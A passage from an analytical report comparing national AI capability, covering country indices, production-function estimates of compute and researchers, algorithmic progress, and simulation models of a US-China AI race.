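| 2 | China, 40.2 | China, 37.0 |
| 3 | United Kingdom, 27.2 | India, 21.6 |
| 4 | India, 25.5 | South Korea, 17.2 |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates, 22.7 | United Kingdom, 16.6 |
| 6 | France, 22.5 | Singapore, 16.4 |
| 7 | South Korea, 20.5 | Spain, 16.4 |
| 8 | Germany, 18.5 to 20.5 | United Arab Emirates, 16.1 |
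| 9 | Japan, 18.5 | Japan, 16.0 |
| 10 | Singapore, 18.2 | Canada, 15.6 |

Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* gives the newer scores for the first five countries. The scores for the other five come from a less reliable secondary report, Ullah's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*.

In the newer ranking, only 1.7 points separate fourth place from tenth, so the order of those seven countries means very little. Under the older weights, the yes-or-no question of whether a country had a national strategy was worth more than twice that gap.

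The two columns don't form a trend either, because the two editions rank the same year differently. The older edition put India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023. Outlook Business reports that in the newer edition India rose from seventh in 2023 to third in 2024, and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth. The newer edition thus ranks both countries three places lower for 2023, probably because of the new list of indicators, though revised data may have contributed.

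Measures of activity contribute a good deal to India's third place. The Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) reports that India led on AI skills and hiring, and came second for AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and for the tone of social media conversations about AI. But India attracted less private AI investment in 2025 ($4.09 billion) than the United Kingdom ($5.90 billion), France ($4.36 billion) or Canada ($4.28 billion), according to The Indian Express' *India has 50K-strong AI talent pool but leads world in net outflows* (2026). France, the home of Mistral, isn't in the newer top ten.

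Stanford also ranks countries per capita. Luxembourg led that ranking for 2023 with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. The per-capita ranking is of little use for predicting which countries will build frontier models, because a training run needs the same number of chips whatever the country's population.

### Other indices

Composite comparisons like this predate the current race in language models. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, built an AI Potential Index for the United States and China from four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. China's score was about half that of the United States.

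The news organisation Tortoise Media publishes a broader index, the Global AI Index. Its fifth edition, in 2024, covered 83 countries, and Fattorini and colleagues count 122 indicators in it, including general ones such as total public spending on research. SecurityInformed explains that Tortoise separates scale, a country's total AI capacity, from intensity, its capacity relative to population and economy. A forecaster can therefore use the scale measure alone.

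An index from a Chinese state institute also ranks the United States first and China second, but with a much smaller gap between them. It covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China, with the third country about 20 points behind China. China's score is 77% of the American score in this index, compared with 47% in Stanford's latest edition.

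The gap also moves in opposite directions on the two indices. On the Chinese index it shrank from 22.0 points for 2023 to 20.0 for 2024 and 18.0 for 2025. Stanford's published gap grew from 30 points for 2023 to 42 for 2024, although some of that growth may come from the change of indicators. If the trends continued in a straight line, China would overtake in about 2034 on the Chinese index, while on Stanford's it never would. Both projections are based only on the indicators that each institute chose.

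Indexes that measure other aspects of AI can put a different country first. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, scores the use of AI in places such as factories, ports and power systems. China comes first with 96.0 and South Korea second with 94.2, while the United States is not in the top eight. The Swiss business school IMD's *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) puts the United States first, followed by Singapore, the Netherlands and Denmark. China is seventh overall but second on technology and infrastructure, according to VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026). The IMD ranking also scores governance, and 37 of its 88 criteria come from a survey of executives.

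The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), Boston Consulting Group's think tank, looks more directly at the inputs to building AI: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It concludes that the United States has kept its lead through talent and capital, while China has continued to close the gap in compute and follows quickly in frontier models. This is a consultancy's view, but identifying each country's strong inputs is more informative than giving one total, because readers can then consider which inputs are holding a country back.

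### What adding hides

A weighted average treats its inputs as substitutes, so in the 2024 edition a country can offset a ten-point loss on infrastructure with a 30-point gain on public opinion, which has a third of infrastructure's weight. With equal weights, a country C with no compute and perfect scores on talent and adoption would score 67, higher than both A and B.

The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, would give A 48, B 59 and C zero. This penalizes a missing input, but it doesn't fit Stanford's scaling, which gives a zero to the lowest country on each indicator. A country could then score zero overall because it had the slowest internet. The index makers would have to change the scaling and would still have to decide which inputs a country can't do without.

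The *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all the computing power behind notable models depends on chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. An interruption there could stop the leading countries' progress, but the tool's rankings don't reflect this risk, and Taiwan isn't among the 36 countries it covers.

The indicators are also a poor match for frontier capability. Counts of papers and their citations make up about 12% of the score in the 2024 edition, against 5% for counts of notable and foundation models (large general-purpose models). The model counts don't account for quality, so a record-breaking model adds no more than one that trails it by a year. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* reports that the Chinese count doubled from 15 notable models in 2023 to 30 in 2025, while the American count fell from 61 to 50. This is evidence of a larger Chinese industry, but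 only indirect evidence of better Chinese models. The top two countries are far closer on Arena, as the previous section described, than on the index.

A country's current rank also doesn't show whether it will lead in the future. The newest scores cover 2024, and nearly all the models whose lags analysts now measure were released after that. The index's stocks and yearly totals leave out growth rates, which any forecast depends on.

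Stanford HAI claims less for the tool than many of its readers do. Its *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes the purpose as a transparent evaluation of each country, based on the user's own preferences, that can guide policy and highlight centres of excellence. An earlier description, reproduced on the page *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, called single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky" and left the reader to set the weights. The current version has default weights, but users can still change them with sliders. This is a fair answer to the complaint about weights but not to the one about substitution, because the tool still adds up the scores at any slider setting. Stanford HAI comes closest to a forecast when it says that the innovation sub-index shows which countries have the infrastructure to support future progress.

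That remark could be tested, but none of the work on indices cited here compares a country's scores with the later capability of its models. Predicting that the United States and China will hold the first two places would prove little, since hardly anyone doubted it. A useful test would have to remove the model counts from the index, so that past models weren't used to predict later ones, and then check whether the remaining indicators predicted the order of the countries below the top two or the size of the American lead. Many of the 36 countries have no model near the frontier, so even a good result would depend on a handful of cases.

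## Estimating what compute and researchers each contribute

A composite index adds up its inputs using weights that its designers chose. A production function, a standard tool of growth economics, instead multiplies the inputs, each raised to an exponent, and relates them to a measurable output. Analysts can use the exponents to estimate how many extra researchers a country would need to make up for a shortage of chips.

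### Five decades of progress in one equation

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, related five decades of AI progress to computing power and researchers with the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is progress in AI, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers and A their productivity, which includes all other factors that affect progress. The exponent α is an elasticity, meaning that 1% more compute gives α% more progress. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles the output.

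For K, Douglas and Verstyuk divided each year's US private investment in computers by the price of computing power, added up the results over the years and subtracted depreciation. For L, they counted the people working in the United States as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both measures are much broader than AI, but this doesn't matter if AI's share of each stays constant, because A then accounts for the difference.

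They compared the equation with six measures of output: papers, patents, the ratings of chess programs, a language test, an image test and an index of their own. The index combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs. When a model beats a record, the index rises by an amount that depends on the size of the improvement, the number of results the benchmark has attracted and the number of benchmarks added in the past year. The index can keep rising after models reach the maximum scores on its early benchmarks.

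Douglas and Verstyuk took α from the US national accounts instead of fitting it to any of these series. They could do this because, in a competitive market with this production function, an input's exponent equals its share of income. Pay makes up about 80% of value added in the scientific research industry, which leaves 0.2 for compute. Capital's share in the whole US economy is 0.45. The only number they fitted to each series was the average level of A, which shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope.

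The share of variation that the equation accounts for (R²) ranges from 0.66 for the image test to 0.88 for papers and 0.93 for patents. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any two steadily growing series will track each other fairly well, and the benchmark series have only 9 to 22 observations each.

The equation also offers a simple explanation for why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while, under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two. In ten years compute doubles five times, or grows 32-fold, and 32 raised to compute's exponent of 0.2 is 2. This explanation works only if the number of researchers stays constant. If it grew by 3% a year, output would double in about seven and a half years. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's Law has been the main driver of AI progress. This is consistent with researchers having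 the larger exponent, because an input's contribution is its exponent times its growth rate, and compute grew far faster.

Benchmark scores doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the equation predicts, probably because AI's share of all computing rose. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, and the compute behind landmark models doubled every six months over that period. With α at 0.2, a six-month doubling of compute implies that progress doubles every two and a half years, close to the benchmark trend. The exponent may therefore be about right for the past, while the assumption that AI's share stayed constant is wrong.

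### Whose cost shares?

The value of 0.2 describes American research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar estimate from US National Science Foundation data, which puts labour at about 70% of research spending. AI laboratories spend their money very differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest went on compute, the exponents would be about one third for researchers and two thirds for compute, nearly the reverse of those for research in general.

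| Source of the cost share | Exponent on compute | Lead in output from 10× the compute | Researchers needed to cancel that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research industry | 0.2 | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| All US research spending | 0.3 | 2.0× | 2.7× |
| AI laboratories | 0.67 | 4.6× | 100× |

A tenfold gap in compute spending is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A Chinese laboratory could make up for a tenfold gap with fewer than twice as many researchers under the first row's exponent, but would need a hundred times as many under the last row's, which is not feasible. The last row is more relevant because it comes from firms that build AI models, although it leaves out costs such as data.

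### When researchers can replace chips

All three rows share the assumption that researchers and compute replace each other at a particular rate. Economists measure that rate with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. In the Cobb-Douglas function σ is always 1. A more general function lets it take other values:

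F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research effort, and γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Suppose a country starts with one unit of each input and γ is 0.5, so its research effort is 1. Its compute is fixed, perhaps by export controls, and it adds researchers.

| σ | Effort with 2× the researchers | With 10× | With 100× |
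|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (impossible to substitute) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the country's researchers raises its effort by 47% in the first row, 33% in the third and nothing in the last. The differences between rows are modest until the increase in researchers is large. When σ is 0.5, effort can never exceed 2 however many researchers are added, because they end up waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

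A country could increase its research labour a hundredfold by running AI systems, but not by hiring people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) defines research labour as human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Once the AI researchers outnumber the human ones, a country with ten times the chips has close to ten times the labour, and talent stops being a separate advantage. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems in-house had grown 100-fold in six months.

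### Why the estimates conflict

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 yearly observations of wages, compute prices, staff numbers and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. Their estimate was 2.58, which means compute and staff are easy to substitute for each other.

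Their second model measures compute in frontier experiments, the number of test runs the size of the latest model that a laboratory has enough compute to run. It estimates an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers contribute nothing without matching experiments.

The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if chips could replace people. But frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell, so a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. If people could easily replace these experiments, laboratories would have spent a larger share on staff. The share fell, which suggests that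 people were a poor replacement.

The truth is probably between the two versions. Laboratories learn a lot from experiments far smaller than a frontier model, which counts against the second version. But they can't test everything at a small scale, so the first version is too optimistic for a country with few chips.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, so the second estimate can't reflect how laboratories adjusted that number as prices changed. The staff counts include salespeople, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the first model's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

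Whether σ is 0.89 or 1 matters for the debate about AI systems that improve themselves without new chips, because that process eventually stops at any value below 1. It matters much less for comparing countries, since effort in the example above could still rise more than 200-fold at 0.89 before reaching the ceiling. To forecast which country will lead, forecasters need to know whether σ is near 1 or near 0.

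Work from 2026 hasn't settled this question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, and its model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

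Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether AI already raises research productivity enough to make AI progress accelerate without growth in other inputs. This would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. A country that leads on capability therefore shouldn't yet expect its lead to widen by itself, although the gap between 9% and 15% is small for such an uncertain calculation.

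### Methods that work better at scale

The discussion so far has assumed that a better method is equally useful to everyone, but Ho and colleagues suggested that methods may save more compute in large training runs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×, but warned that its extrapolations neglected the effect of scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than 2×. Together, including the change of architecture since 2012, they were worth 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×.

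They then trained models of different sizes with two architectures, the LSTM, which was standard in the early 2010s, and the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimated that switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. The gains from both changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain of 3,360×, measured in logarithms.

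At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain could be as low as 20×. Between that scale and the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of 2023, the gain grows by about 2.3× for every tenfold increase in compute. The largest Transformer in the experiments had just 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. A small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change them a lot. The work also doesn't cover reasoning models.

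American and Chinese laboratories all build on the Transformer, so its advantage over the LSTM no longer separates them. But a new method whose benefit also grows with compute would widen the gap between the two countries, because a leader with ten times the compute would gain about twice as much from it. The country with less compute might also be slower to find such a method, since it can look unremarkable in small experiments.

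Scale also affects how a compute ratio converts into a lag in months. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant 2×, so the yearly improvement is zero. If much of the progress credited to better methods actually comes from more compute, the yearly gain from methods in the conversion formula should be smaller, which makes the estimated lag longer.

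### Applying the equation to countries

Douglas and Verstyuk use American inputs, but their output measures include results from other countries. If a Chinese team sets a benchmark record, the equation counts it as higher productivity among American researchers. This is tolerable in a study of AI as a whole, but simply putting Chinese inputs into the equation won't produce a forecast for China.

Estimating exponents from spending is also unreliable under export controls. The method assumes that firms buy each input until another dollar spent on it is worth no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy all the chips it wants never reaches that point, so its spending on compute would be modest and would make chips look less important than they are.

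A country also needs compute for two purposes: running the experiments that help researchers improve its methods, and training models with those methods. Suppose a country with a tenth of the leader's compute had enough researchers to match the leader's methods exactly. Its models would still be about 10 months behind at the growth rates used in the first section, because it would have only a tenth of the compute for training. In this set-up, more researchers can only prevent a further lag from worse methods.

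### Researchers move

A national head count assumes that the researchers a country trains stay there. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions remain, and suspects that pay is part of the reason. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. India has about 50,000 people with AI skills but also the largest net outflow in the world, according to The Indian Express.

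When researchers move from one country to another, they raise output in the country they join and lower it in the one they leave. Suppose the leader has 100 researchers and the follower 50, and ten of them move to the leader. With an exponent of 0.8 on researchers, the leader's output rises by 8% and the follower's falls by 16%, so the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows by 29%. With the AI laboratories' exponent of a third, the ratio grows by 11%. A forecast that counts researchers by where they trained would miss this change.

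The number of researchers in a country can also be a poor guide to how many work on frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Universities can't train people at that rate, so much of the growth must come from other employers or from abroad.

The effects of talent and compute are also hard to separate in the data. Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had both plenty of chips and the money to hire the best people. DeepSeek has produced notable methods with far less compute, so labs can innovate without abundant chips. But if good researchers tend to join labs with more chips, a regression's estimate for one input may include some of the effect of the other.

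### Ideas cross borders

In most of these equations, progress depends only on a country's or laboratory's own effort. Suppose the United States produces 100 units of new ideas a year and China 40. If neither learns from the other, the American stock of ideas grows 2.5 times as fast as China's. If each learns half of what the other discovers, the United States gains 120 units and China 90, and the ratio falls to 1.3. If each learns everything the other discovers, the ratio is 1, and a country's own researchers give it no lead in methods.

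The amount of sharing can therefore matter more than either exponent. Epoch AI stresses that sharing goes both ways, because American laboratories read Chinese papers and can study openly released Chinese models. An idea that takes a year to spread still gives its inventor a year's advantage.

### What a global model leaves out

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI progress, would need substantial additions before it could compare countries. In GATE, investment in chips, chip factories and research raises the world's effective compute. This lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra economic output pays for further investment. A single planner makes all the decisions to maximise one representative household's consumption over time.

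GATE models one economy with a single planner, so it can't show one country leading another. Running it once with American inputs and once with Chinese inputs would give two separate economies, with no trade in chips, no renting of each other's data centres and no exchange of research. Linking them would require rules for who may buy chips, how fast ideas spread and when researchers emigrate. GATE does model workers who lose their tasks to AI, but they can only move to other tasks or leave the labour force, not move to another country.

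The planner's motive would also have to change, because GATE's planner invests in AI to raise consumption. Two rival governments might invest more than the gain in consumption would justify, just to stay ahead, and each would react to the other's spending.

GATE has an optional setting for research spillovers, in which research benefits people who did not pay for it and so attracts too little investment. In a single economy, this is a reason to subsidise research. Between rival countries, some of the benefit goes to the other country, so a subsidy could speed up AI progress everywhere while shrinking the lead of the country that paid for it.

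GATE also treats better methods as equally valuable at every scale, which its introduction lists as a limitation. If the model were split by country, it would give a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips the full benefit of any idea it copied. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some ideas would be worth only about half as much to that follower, and the model would underestimate its lag.

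## Simulating a whole country: the 2026 AI sovereignty model and an agent-based alternative

Unlike GATE, a simulation of a race has to follow at least two countries, each with its own shortages, delays and decisions. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) designed such a model for a nation and its strategic adversary. They published a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which variables raise or lower which others, and a supplement with suggested values. They leave the working simulation to future research, so the model has not yet produced any dates or rankings.

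### From server cabinets to generations of models

The smallest unit in the model is a server cabinet that holds 32 Nvidia H100 chips and needs electricity and cooling water. The cabinets in a country's data centres make up its national compute, which the country divides between training new models and running finished ones. Each new frontier model requires a certain amount of training compute, training time, data and skilled staff. When a country has built enough frontier models, it reaches the next generation of capability. Clancy and Naugle borrow the idea of generations from fighter jets, where a small fleet of the latest generation can beat a larger fleet of old aircraft.

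Several feedback loops connect these variables. Growth in AI raises demand for chips, power and water, and a shortage prompts investment that adds capacity after a delay. If the new capacity doesn't arrive, growth stalls. A rival's progress also prompts investment, and each country can try to damage the other's inputs. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as an example.

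The model has two outputs, national power and sovereignty. National power combines the compute available for running AI with the number of frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. Sovereignty is the share of that compute and of those models that the country controls. A country that relied entirely on foreign chips and models could have high power and no sovereignty.

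The results are sketched curves without numbers. In them, capability rises quickly, slows as domestic resources run short and then levels off, although foreign resources can prolong the growth. Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and the supplement's findings "extremely preliminary". They also leave out improvements in training methods. According to the estimates in earlier sections, these improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year.

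### From one data centre to a date

The supplement's values allow a rough calculation for a country whose only AI data centre is the size of Alibaba's in Zhangbei, the one Chinese site among the 11 in the supplement.

| Step | Value | Computing power left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 168,128 H100-equivalents | |
| Peak speed per chip | 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 6.7 × 10²⁰ a second |
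| Share used for training | 70% | 4.7 × 10²⁰ a second |
| Time in operation | 80% | 3.8 × 10²⁰ a second |
| Share delivered despite slow memory | 10% | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ a second |
| One day of training | 86,400 seconds | 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total |

The supplement is unclear about whether the 10% is the share delivered or the share lost, but only the first reading gives a realistic speed. Under that reading, each training chip performs 0.32 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about a third of an H100's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of peak for the main stage of training. The peak speed in the table is too high, but the low delivered share compensates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at half the table's figure, even in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Clancy and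 Naugle also compared their calculated training times for recent models with the reported times, and theirs were 0.69 to 1.76 times as long.

The weak point is the figure for the compute a frontier model needs. The supplement sets it at 4.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which this country could supply in little more than a day. It also sets a training run at 1,572 hours, or 65 days, and a generation at five models. If the country started on 1 January 2026, it could train all five at once and reach the next generation in early March.

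That is far too easy, because 4.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP is the median for notable models in 2025, many of which are far from the frontier. The largest model in the same data used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 120 times as much. Training one model of that size would take the country 154 days, and training five would take 768, which moves the date to February 2028.

The requirement also rises over time, and the supplement gives two growth rates. Median training compute grew 1.35× from 2024 to 2025, while spending on hardware suggests growth of 2.4× to 3× a year. After three years, a new model would need 2.5 times today's compute at the lowest of these rates and 27 times at the highest. At the 5× a year that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, it would need 125 times as much.

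Data is a looser limit. The supplement gives the median dataset as 1.48 × 10¹³ FLOP, but the unit must be tokens, since a single chip could perform that many operations in a fraction of a second. Datasets grew by 2.11× in the latest year. At that rate, they would take a little over four years to reach 400 trillion tokens, the low end of the supplement's range for the total supply. High-quality data could run out sooner.

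### Changing one hand-chosen number

The chip counts, median training compute and dataset sizes come from Epoch AI's databases, and the 80% operating time comes from a US government laboratory's report on data centre energy. The figure of 10% delivered is a choice within a range of 1% to 30%. Clancy and Naugle themselves call the figure of five models per generation arbitrary. The next table varies that number for the same country, with each model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In one column the country's compute stays constant, and in the other it grows by 2.6× a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for growth in total capacity.

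| Models needed per generation | Time with constant compute | Time with growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 25 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 20 months |

With constant compute, the time to the next generation is proportional to the number of models chosen. Growth in compute weakens this effect because the country trains the later models with many more chips. Even so, going from one model to ten delays the next generation by 16 months, which is longer than any estimate of China's current lag in this report. No one can determine the right number from data until someone defines a generation by what its models can do.

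### How much compute goes to training

The 70% share for training is based on industry commentary, and Clancy and Naugle expect it to fall over the next five to ten years. An earlier version of the supplement, *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, did not yet include the table of past and future splits.

Data from individual developers suggest a lower share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half for research and training and half for running its products. According to figures Epoch AI took from press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models that year, so about 60% went to training.

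Most of this research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If half to 60% of all compute goes to research, final runs take roughly 5% to 14% of the total. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

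The sovereignty model compares the whole training budget with the compute used in final runs alone, so it underestimates the compute that new generations need. If final runs get 10% of national compute instead of 70%, the five models take about 15 years with constant compute, or nearly three years with growing compute. A follower might be able to give final runs a larger share by copying methods that the leader has already tested. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

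A national total also counts more chips than any single developer can use. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading American developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, the largest user, had 1.7 million. Epoch AI also notes that much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top laboratories.

The split between training and running models is a policy choice as well as an estimate. In the sovereignty model, chips that run finished models operate only 40% of the time. Moving from 70% training to an even split would cut training compute by 29% and raise the compute for running models by 67%. By one of the model's measures, the country would gain national power immediately, but it would reach the next generation of models later.

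### The simulation of China and the United States

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) simulates both countries over 20 years. It represents each country's AI agents as a single number, which grows by a fixed amount each year. Qian and Liu estimate the starting number from people who use generative AI, so an office worker with a chatbot counts as both a worker and an agent. They call the simulation multi-agent, but in an agent-based model, each agent follows its own rules and the national result emerges from their interactions.

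The simulation has five versions, which Qian and Liu had introduced for China alone in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025). They cover human work without AI, AI as a helper, AI as an independent producer, and the last two again with a bonus for connections between agents. With AI as an independent producer, a country's output is the sum of two production functions:

Y = φ_H × N^α × [(1 − ω)R]^(1−α) + φ_A × A^α × [ωR(1 + δs)]^(1−α)

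N is the number of workers, A the number of AI agents, R the capital stock and ω the share of capital that AI uses. φ_H and φ_A are the efficiencies of people and AI, and α is labour's share of income. AI's technical progress, s, rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-curve. Because δ is 0.2, this progress has at most the same effect as giving AI 20% more capital.

| Input | China | United States | Where it comes from |
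|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 770 million | 159 million | statistics |
| Capital stock in 2019 | $99.6 trillion | $69.1 trillion | statistics |
| AI agents at the start | 149.5 million | 44.5 million | user counts and surveys |
| New agents a year | 5 million | 1.5 million | judgement; same growth rate assumed for both |
| Year of fastest AI progress | 5 | 3 | judgement, from product launches |
| AI's share of capital | 5% | 15% | judgement |
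| AI efficiency (φ_A) | 483 | 688 | calculated from GDP |

The simulation's output is total production in dollars. A country could raise its production by using more AI in its factories and offices even while its best model fell further behind, so the simulation is about production and competitiveness and can't predict which country will have the most capable models.

Without AI, China produces $9.0 trillion and the United States $15.9 trillion. With AI as a helper, the American gain stays larger than the Chinese one, which Qian and Liu attribute to better American infrastructure and collaboration. But once AI has matured, the two gains differ only because labour's share of income differs, and according to the equation they are 23.6% for the United States and 23.4% for China. Connections between agents eventually add another 0.87% for the United States and 0.42% for China. When AI produces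 independently, the United States stays ahead but China's output grows faster.

### Where China's catch-up comes from

The calibration, which means choosing parameters so that the model reproduces known data, gives AI an implausibly large role. Qian and Liu calculated what people would have produced in 2019 at their 2010 efficiency and credited the rest of GDP to AI, including any increase from better management, newer machines or inflation. By this method, AI produced about 41% of China's GDP and 29% of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

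The result is also sensitive to ω, AI's share of capital. Qian and Liu list 5% for China but use 15% for both countries when they compare their output. With 15%, the United States produces $21.4 trillion after 20 years. Putting other shares into their equation gives the following results for the same year.

| AI's share of China's capital | China's output |
|---|---|
| 5% | $16.7 trillion |
| 10% | $19.1 trillion |
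| 15% | $20.8 trillion |
| 20% | $22.1 trillion |

China is 22% behind with the listed value, 3% behind with the value used in the run, and ahead if the share is above about 17%. Nothing in the simulation's data shows which case is correct.

In further runs, Qian and Liu improved only China's inputs. They assumed that China would add more AI agents each year, basing the growth on installations of industrial robots, which are a poor proxy for software. They also let China's AI efficiency approach the American value, using benchmark gaps of 21.7% at the end of 2023 and 3.4% a year later. They held the American value constant for 20 years. If China's efficiency reaches 688, its output after 20 years is about $26 trillion with a capital share of 15%, well above America's, but only $20 trillion with the listed 5%. China's overtaking of America depends on the assumption that only China improves.

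### What a simulation can add

Neither model is ready to forecast who will lead in frontier AI, but the sovereignty model describes processes that a single equation leaves out, such as delay. Suppose a country's chips need 540 megawatts, about what Zhangbei draws including cooling and other losses, and the country doubles its chips every year. If the grid can supply 1,080 megawatts, the chips reach that limit after a year. If the country only then starts building new power plants, and they take three years, it can run only an eighth of its chips just before the plants open. An equation that counts installed chips would overstate the country's usable compute eightfold.

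Feedback also affects the outcome, because a country with idle chips will probably stop buying more. Chip efficiency matters too. According to the supplement, Zhangbei uses 2.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis uses 1.0, so the same power supply runs nearly three times as much compute with Colossus 2's equipment as with Zhangbei's.

Simulations can also compare ways of allocating resources, but the answer depends on the equations. Qian and Liu found that if AI helps workers, China's output is highest when AI gets 24% of the capital. If AI is an independent producer, their calibration implies a best share of about 87% after 20 years. A government would need to know which equation was right before using either number.

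Some existing models have these features. In *GATE*, expanding computing capacity quickly costs extra, and the planner divides compute between training and running models. RAND has modelled two economies competing for artificial general intelligence, with gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. In its model, better technology leads to wider deployment, experience from deployment improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. RAND uses Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model repeatedly with randomly drawn inputs to produce a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. The sovereignty model will also need Monte Carlo simulation, because many of its inputs are guesses.

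## Estimating how much computing power China will have

The simulations in the previous section start from a stock of chips. For China, analysts have to estimate that stock from company filings, indictments, tenders and press reports. They look at five channels: legal imports, chips from Chinese factories, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese firms through intermediaries, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

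### The stock at the start of 2026

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
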